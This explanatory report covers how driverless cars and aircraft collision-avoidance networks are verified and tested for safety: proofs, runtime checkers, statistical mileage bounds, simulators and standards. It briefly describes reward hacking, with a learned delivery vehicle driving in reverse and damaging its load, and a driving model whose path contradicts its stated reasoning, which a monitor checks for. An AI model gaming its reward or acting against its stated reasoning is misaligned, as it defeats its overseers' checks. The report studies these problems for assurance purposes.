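The table that the networks replaced can also serve as a complete specification. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applied this idea to two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbing and descending. They trained networks on every entry in the tables, then tested them on the same entries. Wherever a network was wrong, they stored the right answer in a list of corrections. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the input isn't on it.

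The turning system has 40 networks with 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 possible inputs each. Their outputs are correct for 99.65 percent of these, so about 7,500 of 2.15 million inputs need a correction. The vertical system has nine networks with 4,053,465 inputs each, and its outputs are correct for 97.77 percent of them. With the corrections, both systems match their tables on every entry.

Developers usually keep test data separate from training data to measure how well a network performs on new inputs. In this system no new inputs exist, so the team trained and tested on the same data and let the networks memorise it. If a network performs worse, the only effect is a longer list. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks in its guidance for a bound on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Christensen and colleagues argue that this gap is exactly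 zero for their system.

The guarantee covers only the entries in the table. Real distances and angles fall between these entries, and the system rounds each to the nearest one. Earlier work on Safety Nets, from 2021, proved agreement over continuous ranges of inputs, but for a more restricted set of situations. The systems studied are also much smaller than the real one. The turning system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and a realistic version would have about 1.2 billion inputs per network.

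A computer can work through a billion combinations of inputs, but not every possible camera image. If each of d inputs can take k values, there are kᵈ combinations, so each additional input multiplies the work by k. The aircraft networks have three or four inputs, while the 52-by-52 picture has 8,112. The method also requires knowing the right answer for every combination in advance. Engineers calculated the aircraft tables from a mathematical model of encounters, but no such model gives the right answer for a picture of a street.

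### What programs can prove about pictures

Verification programs don't have to go through inputs one by one, as the toy example showed, so they can also prove some things about pictures. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines case splitting with bounds that are tighter than simple intervals, and runs on graphics processors. In the main part of the competition it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Its results on five sets of questions, from Ladner and colleagues, show how far the method reaches:

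| Network | Weights and other parameters | Numbers per input | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

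The program answered every question about the largest network, so size alone is evidently not the obstacle. But the questions about pictures are much more modest than those about aircraft. They concern local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every picture that differs from a given picture by at most δ in each pixel value. The traffic-sign networks mostly failed because they are fragile. For 36 of the 45 questions, the program found a slightly altered picture that the network labels differently.

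These proofs can be wrong, because verification programs have bugs. The winner gave one wrong answer in the main part of the competition, and the fourth-place program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, which two researchers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, gave no such answers.

On a set of small transformers, a type of network also common in language models, one program reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the overall winner reported proofs for 123. The designers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so false proofs on this set would be hard to detect. The organisers eventually want programs to produce proofs that others can check. Rounding is another weak point, because many proofs treat numbers as exact but computers round them. This can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

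### Robustness is not safe driving

Robustness by itself is easy to achieve, since a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is perfectly robust. A fairer measure is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the network is right and a program has proved that no small change alters the answer. The competition report gives figures for networks that researchers trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, specifically to make such proofs possible. One network was right on 84 percent of the pictures and provably robust on 66 percent when each pixel value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. Another was right on 57 percent and provably robust on 35 percent when the changes could be up to 8 steps.

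Ordinary networks get well over 95 percent of these photographs right. A developer who insisted on proofs might therefore choose a detector that misses more people in exchange for a guarantee about tiny changes to the pictures.

The changes that matter on a road are much bigger. If a dark coat moves one pixel against a white wall, some pixel values change by nearly the full range of 255. Some researchers verify networks against camera movement directly. In one set of competition questions, the camera moves or turns slightly in front of an indoor object, and the winner proved 93 of 100 cases. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

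A cleverer approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates pictures. In another set of questions, this generator produces a camera image from five numbers: the distance to a vehicle ahead and four that control the surroundings. The program then checks whether a network that estimates the distance from that image gets it right, within a margin, for all values in a small range. This reduces the number of inputs from thousands to five, and the winner settled 20 of the 21 questions. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a vehicle with a ladder sticking out of the back.

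Each of these proofs also concerns a single picture or output. A car can label every pedestrian correctly and still pass too close to one.

### Substitutes for code review

One substitute for reading the code is neuron coverage, the share of units that the tests activate. Its weakness is visible even in the toy network. Suppose training had produced this version instead:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) + 2·ReLU(−x − 0.25)

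A tester tries x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. The output is 0.5 for both, the same as the original network's, and each input activates a different one of the two units, so neuron coverage is 100 percent. Yet this network doesn't steer at all when the car is within 25 cm of the lane centre, and it steers 50 percent too hard when the car is a metre away. It also satisfies the formal specification, because its output never exceeds 1.5.

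In a larger network, behaviour depends on which units are active together, but neuron coverage only counts them one at a time. A few dozen varied pictures may activate most units while testing almost none of the combinations. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that the network works, although low coverage is a reasonable sign that the tests are too similar.

Explanation tools analyse individual decisions. A common kind colours each pixel by how much a small change in it would change the network's output (∂f/∂xᵢ). This helps developers debug the network, because if the zebra crossing is bright and the person on it is not, they have probably found one of the false patterns described earlier. But the picture covers only one input, whereas a reviewer can learn from a line of code what it does for every input. The picture also shows where the network is sensitive without explaining why.

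Some newer driving models write out their reasoning in words and then produce a path for the car. A reviewer can read the reasoning, but the path can contradict it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares the two while the car is driving. A mismatch is a useful warning, but a match shows only that two outputs of the same model agree, and the model may have missed a pedestrian in both.

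### A simple program that can overrule the network

Engineers can also leave the complicated part unverified and limit it with something simpler, like the safety cage described earlier. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses a doer/checker/fallback design as its reference. The "doer", which can be a learned planner, proposes what the car should do next. A separate checker allows the proposal or intervenes, and if it intervenes, a fallback takes over. The version in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts the car's next several states under the proposed command. If any state is unsafe, it rejects the command, and the car slows down and follows its lane instead.

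The checker can be short enough to verify by conventional means. One well-known set of rules for it is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which defines safe distances with formulas. In a simplified version, a car travelling at speed v behind another at speed w needs a gap of at least

d = vρ + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where ρ is the response time, b is how hard the car itself will brake and B is how hard the car in front might brake. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, b is 5 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then 10 + 40 − 25 = 25 metres. The checker vetoes any proposal that would bring the car closer than that. However strange the planner's proposals are, the car can stop behind the one in front, provided that the inputs and the assumptions about braking are right.

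Those assumptions bring back the vague language of traffic law. If the car in front might brake at 10 m/s², the minimum gap rises from 25 to 30 metres. Somebody has to choose the braking figure based on what is reasonable to expect.

The inputs are the bigger problem, because the checker has to know where the other car is. It can allow for limited errors. If the measured distance may be off by 2 metres, the engineer adds 2 metres to the required gap, and if the measurement arrives 0.2 seconds late, another 4 metres. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stresses that a monitor must allow for such delays and intervene before the safety margin is used up. But no extra margin helps if perception misses a motorcycle entirely, because the checker then measures the gap to the next vehicle, 60 metres further on, and approves the distance even though its calculation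 is correct.

An end-to-end system may never list the objects it detects, so the checker needs its own perception. Laser scanners and radar help because they measure distance without a trained network. But the checker still has to determine which echoes come from solid objects and predict where those objects will go, and developers often use learned components for both.

Some designs add a monitor for unfamiliar situations. The *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) has one monitor that checks whether the car is behaving correctly and another that looks for scenes unlike those in development and testing. If either finds a problem, the system can reduce what it attempts to do, and it records the data for the developers. One way to detect unfamiliar scenes is to train a network to compress and rebuild camera images, then flag any it rebuilds badly. But this detector is also learned, and "unfamiliar"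 is no easier to specify than "pedestrian". The detector may also raise no alarm when the main network misses a person on a street that otherwise looks ordinary.

The checker can allow a dangerous proposal or stop a harmless one. Both errors are hard to measure, because once the checker has intervened, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Some researchers therefore record simulated drives and replay them with the checker switched on. Safeguards can also fail together, so *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing them in combination as well as separately. If the planner, the checker and the fallback all rely on the same camera and network, all three fail when a motorcycle goes undetected. A proof about the checker therefore does not show how often perception fails, which developers can only learn by measuring it.

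## How much testing would show that a driverless car is safe?

The most direct way to measure how often a driverless car fails is to let it drive and count the crashes. Fatal crashes matter most, but they are rare. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A small test fleet could therefore drive for years without killing anyone, even if it were much more dangerous than human drivers.

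### What a clean record shows

Suppose a fleet drives T miles without a death. If deaths happen at a constant rate of λ per mile, independently of each other, the chance of such a record is e^(−λT). The higher the rate, the smaller the chance. Statisticians commonly reject any rate that would produce the record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

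After a million miles without a death, this bound is 3 deaths per million miles, about 275 times the human rate. It falls to the human rate after about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock published these calculations in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Google's 55 test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

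A good car can easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive if, more realistically, it has some crashes. All their figures are for 95 percent confidence:

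| What the test should show | Miles, counting deaths | Miles, counting reported injuries | Miles, counting reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The event rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the cars' true death rate is 20 percent lower than the human rate and gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rate is only 5 percent lower, the test would take 215 billion miles. These figures also treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

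A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but the public would be sharing the road with them before their safety had been shown. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to measure driverless cars' safety accurately until large numbers of them are in use.

### Thirty million hours, and the lesson from aircraft

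The 2022 text of the European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify a different one. By the same formula, a fleet would need 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours without a death to show that it meets this criterion. At an average of 40 km/h, that is 1.2 billion kilometres, which would take a hundred cars 34 years of driving around the clock. At that speed, the criterion equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the American rate of 2013.

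Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades earlier. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

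The two NASA researchers also examined a possible shortcut, in which developers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. For one experimental program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Finding the last one would take 42 years, even if tests ran a thousand times faster than normal operation.

Redundancy doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than there would be if the versions failed independently.

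Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why later fixes achieve so little. Faults that cause frequent errors tend to show up first, so the ones that remain rarely cause errors. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure, so 1,000 hours without failure give only a 50% chance of another 1,000.

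The requirement for cars is less strict. A limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour instead of 10⁻⁹ reduces the necessary testing from 3 billion hours to 30 million. A large commercial fleet can accumulate that many hours, but only once it is carrying passengers.

### When miles can be added together

The 3/T bound holds only if the car stays the same, the test miles resemble the miles it will drive later, and events are independent. Each of these conditions is hard to meet in a real test programme.

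Developers keep changing the software during testing, and strictly speaking the count of test miles should restart from zero after each change. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that a constant failure rate may still be a fair approximation if a simple safety subsystem catches most of the learned part's errors and so keeps the overall rate steady. This argument doesn't apply to an end-to-end system without such a subsystem.

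A fleet can also drive 275 million miles without a death and still have little evidence of its safety in particular conditions. If only a tenth of those miles were at night, the upper bound on its death rate for night driving alone would be about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the overall human rate. The record would be weak evidence of how safe the fleet would be if it switched to mostly night driving.

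Deaths are probably not independent of one another, because all the cars run the same network. Suppose they come in threes, because an unfamiliar kind of ice causes three cars to crash in the same storm. The same number of deaths then comes from a third as many separate events, so the fleet needs to drive 825 million miles instead of 275 million.

Most test cars have also had a trained person ready to take over, so their crash record reflects the car and the person together. Developers can estimate afterwards whether the car would have crashed if the person had not taken over, but to do so they have to model what everyone else on the road would have done.

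### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

Developers always know something about a car before it goes on the road, and this prior evidence can shorten the test. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as the car drives more miles. But an assessor can rarely justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and when failures are few, arbitrary choices about those probabilities can determine the result.

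Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90 percent confident that this car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers". It then uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with that belief. In the worst case for a clean record, the car either only just meets its goal ε or is only just worse than the limit p that the assessor wants to claim. Driving n clean miles multiplies the odds that the car meets its goal by e^((p−ε)n).

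Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and calculated how many clean miles would bring the assessor to 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident has odds of 9 to 1, so the odds must roughly double, which takes 69 million miles. If the assessor starts out 10 percent confident, the odds are 1 to 9 and must increase by a factor of 171. That takes 476 million miles, far more than the standard calculation requires.

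By the same formula, an assessor who starts with 95 percent confidence needs no test miles, so that prior confidence needs evidence behind it. Zhao and colleagues would base it on simulations, on conventional verification of simple safety subsystems, and on how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be free of safety faults. As the previous section explained, though, a verified checker still depends on perception.

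The track record is also hard to establish. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next project succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if all n projects so far have succeeded and nothing was known beforehand about the odds. A 90 percent chance therefore requires eight successes in a row. If "success" means being a hundred times safer than human drivers, confirming a single success by driving would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

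The method also requires far more driving than the classical calculation when people die during testing. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim that the car is 20 percent safer than human drivers takes 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the classical calculation. The assessor's stated belief gives no support to death rates between the very ambitious goal and the claimed rate, so the record must be good enough to suggest that the car has met the goal.

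Evidence from one place or season can partly count toward showing safety in another. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a hypothetical car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The earlier study has a similar example with two cities. After 69 million clean miles in one city, an assessor who is 99 percent sure that the other is no more dangerous still needs 19 million miles there. An assessor who is only 80 percent sure needs about 170 million.

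### Staging the dangerous situations

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can save time by staging dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. The European Commission lists a minimum set of scenarios. In one, another vehicle cuts in while the automated car is closing on it at 60 km/h. A car with belted passengers must avoid the crash if it has more than 1.64 seconds to collision at that moment and the other vehicle was visible shortly beforehand.

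This can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose dangerous cut-ins happen once every 10,000 miles, and the developer wants to show that they cause less than one death per 100 million miles (both figures are invented). The car would meet 10,000 cut-ins over that distance, so fewer than one in 10,000 can be fatal. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 cut-in test runs without a fatal outcome would show this, instead of 300 million miles on the road.

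But the result depends on how often cut-ins happen. If they really happen every 1,000 miles, the bound from the same runs is ten times higher. The staged cut-ins must also have the same mix of speeds, angles and weather as real ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a car's operating conditions by how often each scenario occurs, because a list of possible scenarios is not enough to calculate the risk.

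Cut-ins are also only one scenario in the catalogue. The total risk per mile is the sum of fᵢpᵢ over all scenarios, where fᵢ is how often scenario i occurs per mile and pᵢ is the chance that the car fails in it. A total calculated from the catalogue leaves out the risk from any scenario not listed there. The Commission therefore requires manufacturers to generate further scenarios for foreseeable critical situations, and says they should not limit the parameters to values already observed.

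This makes the catalogue longer, but nobody has a complete list of what can happen on a road to check it against. Developers can only keep driving and see whether something new turns up. The zero-event bound then applies again. To show that dangerous unlisted situations arise less than once per 100 million miles, developers must drive 300 million miles without meeting one.

Even a catalogue of test scenarios that seems complete may miss differences that affect a neural network. For example, "a pedestrian crosses the road" covers a man carrying a ladder, but the network may detect him much less reliably than other pedestrians.

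### How far to trust a simulator

A simulator can run a cut-in thousands of times without endangering anyone, repeat it exactly, and change one detail at a time. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion. The simulated miles are evidence of how the car would behave on real roads only to the extent that the simulator resembles those roads in the ways that affect the car's decisions.

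Developers can check a simulator piece by piece. They brake a real car on a wet track and compare its stopping distance with the simulated one. They recreate a photographed street in the simulator, give the network both the photograph and the artificial image, and compare what it detects. They compare the gaps and speeds that simulated drivers choose with those in recorded traffic. They also rerun complete drives or track tests in the simulator to see whether the simulated car behaves as the real one did. The European Commission asks manufacturers for a summary of their simulator's credibility assessment and a statement of the uncertainty in their results.

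Stopping distances are easy to simulate because the physics is well understood. Images are harder, because an artificial pedestrian who looks convincing to a person may still lack some pattern that the network relies on. Human behavior is harder still, because when the simulated car brakes or swerves differently from the one in the recording, the other drivers should react differently too, and the recording cannot show how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* cautions that simulated reconstructions of what would have happened depend on the model and may not settle the question.

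Comparisons between the simulator and the track cover only a sample of cases. If the two agree in 300 out of 300 tests, we can conclude from the 3/n rule only that they disagree in less than 1 percent of such cases. The cut-in claim above allowed a fatal failure in one case out of 10,000, so if the two disagree in close to 1 percent of cases, the simulator could miss about a hundred times as many fatal failures as the claim allows.

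It helps to measure how close the simulated car comes to a collision. If the real and simulated cars always stop within 20 centimetres of each other, and the simulated car stops 3 metres short of the obstacle, a small error in the simulator is unlikely to matter. Such margins are good evidence about braking but much weaker evidence about perception, because a slight change in the scene can make the network stop detecting a pedestrian.

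The rules for this kind of evidence are still developing. The same 2026 paper reports that other researchers have called for a firmer statistical basis for scenario testing, including rules for when to stop testing and for claims about how faithful a simulation is. In October 2026, a UN working group was still considering parts of its provisions on testing and credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

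### Making rare events common

Even in a simulator, ordinary traffic produces few crashes. Importance sampling speeds up testing by generating dangerous situations far more often than they occur in ordinary traffic, then giving each crash a correspondingly smaller weight when estimating the crash rate.

Suppose one encounter in 100,000 is a very sudden cut-in (again an invented figure). The tester simulates 10,000 encounters and makes half of them sudden cut-ins. Each of these is overrepresented by a factor of 50,000, so each crash among them counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. If the car crashes in 50 of the 5,000 sudden cut-ins and in none of the ordinary encounters, the estimate is

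50 × (1/50,000) / 10,000 = 10⁻⁷ crashes per encounter

Without the reweighting, a tester would have to simulate about 10 million encounters to see one crash. Related methods adjust the sampling during testing to concentrate on situations in which the car has come close to crashing.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of the one in 100,000 figure and of the simulator that produced the crashes. It also assumes that ordinary encounters are safe. The tester ran 5,000 of those without a crash, which by itself puts an upper bound of 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000, on their crash rate. That bound is thousands of times higher than the estimate. For a conventional braking system, there are good physical reasons to expect trouble mainly at short distances and high speeds. A trained network may also fail on a quiet street because of someone's coat, and a tester who concentrates on sudden cut-ins won't find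 that failure.

### Counting crashes and near misses

Another way to shorten the wait is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, reasoning that seat belts and air bags will continue to keep most crashes from becoming fatal. He estimated that the test would require about a million miles, which a hundred cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each.

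This assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. The United States had about 174 reported crashes for each traffic death in 2013. Driverless cars' crashes could be deadlier if more of them involved pedestrians, whom seat belts and air bags don't protect. If a driverless fleet had half as many crashes but each was three times as likely to kill, the fleet would look twice as safe by crash count but cause 50 percent more deaths.

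Near misses are even more common. The European Commission tested several measures of danger on data from a large American study of human drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the October 2026 paper, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on that measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5.

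These are good scores for recognising a dangerous moment, but they don't show that a fleet with fewer such moments will kill fewer people. The thresholds may also not carry over from human drivers, because a computer that reacts faster can safely follow the car ahead more closely. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may show no sign of trouble before it hits them, and if it narrowly misses them, its own log may not record a near miss.

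Developers have also published how often test drivers take over from the car. Zhao and colleagues think the trend in these takeovers is useful for planning but should not be used to support safety claims. The count depends on how cautious the drivers are and which routes they choose. It can also fall as developers fix common, harmless problems, even if the rare deadly ones remain.

All of these counts require records that distinguish different kinds of failure. Some logs record only that a safety monitor was wrong, not whether it missed a danger or braked unnecessarily. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* shows that assessors who try to interpret such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even with detailed logs, researchers cannot confirm that near misses predict deaths in driverless cars until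 they have studied fleets with enough of both.

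## What do the newer standards ask for?

Neither mathematical proof nor test driving can show in advance that a driverless car is safe enough. Under newer standards, developers therefore combine their evidence in a written argument that others can examine. These standards mostly set out what the argument has to cover, whereas the older ISO 26262 lists checks for engineers to run on software.

### Four documents in five years

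ISO 21448 covers cases like the woman behind the umbrella, whom a network can miss even though nothing in the car is broken. ISO published the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in June 2022. It applies to emergency braking and to driving features from level 1 to level 5. It covers incomplete specifications, components that perform too poorly in some situations, and foreseeable misuse. It leaves malfunctions to ISO 26262 and excludes cyberattacks.

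An engineer who follows ISO 21448 looks for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a system without a fault behaves dangerously. An umbrella that hides a face might be one. The engineer can add pictures of umbrellas to the training data, add another kind of sensor, or narrow the ODD, and can then estimate the remaining risk. The engineer must also search for triggering conditions that nobody has thought of yet.

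UL 4600's main requirement is a safety case, a written argument that the product is safe, in which the developer must address a prescribed set of topics. UL, an American standards organisation, first published the standard in April 2020. It covers cars, mining machines, small drones and other products that move without human supervision, and the third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, compare the standard's prompts to the question "Have you considered this?" In *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add their own items.

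ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in mass-produced road vehicles. It has clauses on data sets, testing and retraining. An annex covers how to identify software units in neural networks, a question that participants in the Swedish workshops could not settle. ISO considered detailed requirements impossible because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. The document therefore concentrates on how to build a safety argument for a particular project.

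*Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, points out that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how a learned system can achieve an ASIL, the integrity level used in the older system. Two CARIAD employees proposed rating test methods by how effectively they establish properties such as robustness, with more effective methods earning a higher ASIL. Volkswagen teams already use the scheme, but other companies do not have to accept its ratings. In October 2026 ISO registered projects for Part 1 (definitions) and Part 2 (general requirements) of a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

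ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (April 2025), deals with the automated driving system as a whole. It covers level 3 and level 4 features, from design through testing to operation on the road. It describes a layered safety case and includes an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO says that systems already in operation or under development when the document was published are exempt. ISO has marked this document, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

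### Who chooses the numbers

None of the four documents sets a general limit on risk. They aim for the absence of unreasonable risk, and ISO 26262 defines "unreasonable" according to society's moral concepts, which someone then has to translate into a numerical limit.

ISO 21448 leaves the developer to set an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The criterion might be fewer than one injured pedestrian per 10 million kilometres, and the target might be 30 million test kilometres without such an injury (both figures are invented). UL states that UL 4600 contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable risk level. ISO/PAS 8800 discusses quantitative targets but prescribes no common one. ISO/TS 5083 has a clause on defining risk acceptance criteria, but it gives a numerical criterion only as an example solution. Two companies could therefore follow all four documents and accept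 quite different risks.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop". The evidence might be a test in which the detector found nearly all the pedestrians in time. The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim, for instance because the test streets resemble those where the car will drive. The case also relies on assumptions, for example that the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s² on a wet road. If an assumption is false, the claim may be false even though the test results are genuine.

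A safety case divides large claims into smaller ones until each has direct evidence. Wagner and Carlan work at Edge Case Research, which helped develop UL 4600. Their template begins with the claim that the automated driver is safe enough for its ODD. Three claims support it: the organisation can be trusted to manage safety, the engineers designed and tested the system rigorously, and the company deals properly with hazards that appear in service. Such arguments are usually inductive, so the evidence makes the conclusion more credible without proving it.

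### A safety case for the pedestrian detector

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) describes how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a trained component. It has six stages, and each produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method and explains that developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails. The following example applies the method to the pedestrian detector, using invented figures.

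Scoping establishes what the car needs from the detector. Suppose the car drives in a town at up to 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 19.6 metres to stop, plus 2.8 metres for a brake delay of 0.2 seconds. If the detector needs half a second of pictures, that adds 7 metres. The total is 29.4 metres, so the detector must start collecting pictures of a pedestrian from at least 30 metres away. The evidence is this calculation, the ODD and the hazard analysis. AMLAS assumes that the resulting safety requirement is correct and relies on the safety case for the whole car to justify it, so a mistake about braking on wet leaves would carry over into every later stage.

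Engineers then turn this requirement into one for the network. Suppose the detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. The camera takes ten pictures a second, and the car brakes if the network finds the pedestrian in any of the five pictures taken over half a second. If the network misses pedestrians in 10 percent of single pictures, a developer might calculate that it misses all five 0.1⁵ of the time, or once in 100,000 encounters. But this calculation assumes the misses are independent, and they can share a cause, as when the umbrella hides the woman's face in all five pictures. The requirement should therefore apply to complete encounters. The developer also has to justify why one miss in 10,000 is acceptable.

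At the data stage, the developer must show that the data is relevant (taken with the same type of camera as the car's), accurate (correctly labelled), balanced (with enough examples of each condition) and complete (covering the whole ODD). The evidence might include a table of how many pictures show each of rain, darkness, wheelchairs and umbrellas, and a second team's check of the labels. The table can show that too few pictures include umbrellas, but not that a category is missing because nobody thought of it.

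During model learning, the developers train several candidate networks, record their design choices, and compare the candidates on internal test data. The record and the test results become evidence. The best candidate's score is probably a little too high, because even among ten equally capable networks, the one that happens to suit the test pictures comes first.

A separate team therefore verifies the chosen network on data that the developers have not seen. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 encounters without a miss would support the limit of one in 10,000. But if just 30 of those encounters involve umbrellas, the rule shows only that the network misses fewer than 10 percent of people with umbrellas. The team can add targeted tests, but only if it suspects that umbrellas are a problem.

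For deployment, developers put the network into the car and test the two together, because a dirty windscreen or a slightly tilted camera can make the network perform worse than it did in the laboratory. AMLAS also calls for a log of erroneous outputs but, as with near misses, the log may omit a pedestrian the car never detected. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), for developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 instead, also uses a learned object detector as its example.

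### When the network learns by trial and error

AMLAS was written for networks that learn from labelled examples. Some driving components use reinforcement learning instead, in which the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results. Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS for these components in AMLAS-RL.

The data stage changes most, because there is no fixed set of pictures to inspect. It now produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, and the four data properties apply to the simulator and to the situations the network explores. Requirements concern sequences of actions, since a single steering command is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. Developers must also record the reward function and look for reward hacking, in which the network earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. For example, a delivery vehicle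 might learn to drive everywhere in reverse and damage its load.

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. It loses 10 points of reward for hitting an obstacle and 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone. The developers ran 1,000 tests. A verification team then ran 500 with random starting positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle:

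| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in time in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones (average shown) | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed to meet two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage to reconsider the plans. The result is a good argument for a separate verification team, because the problem didn't show up in the developers' average.

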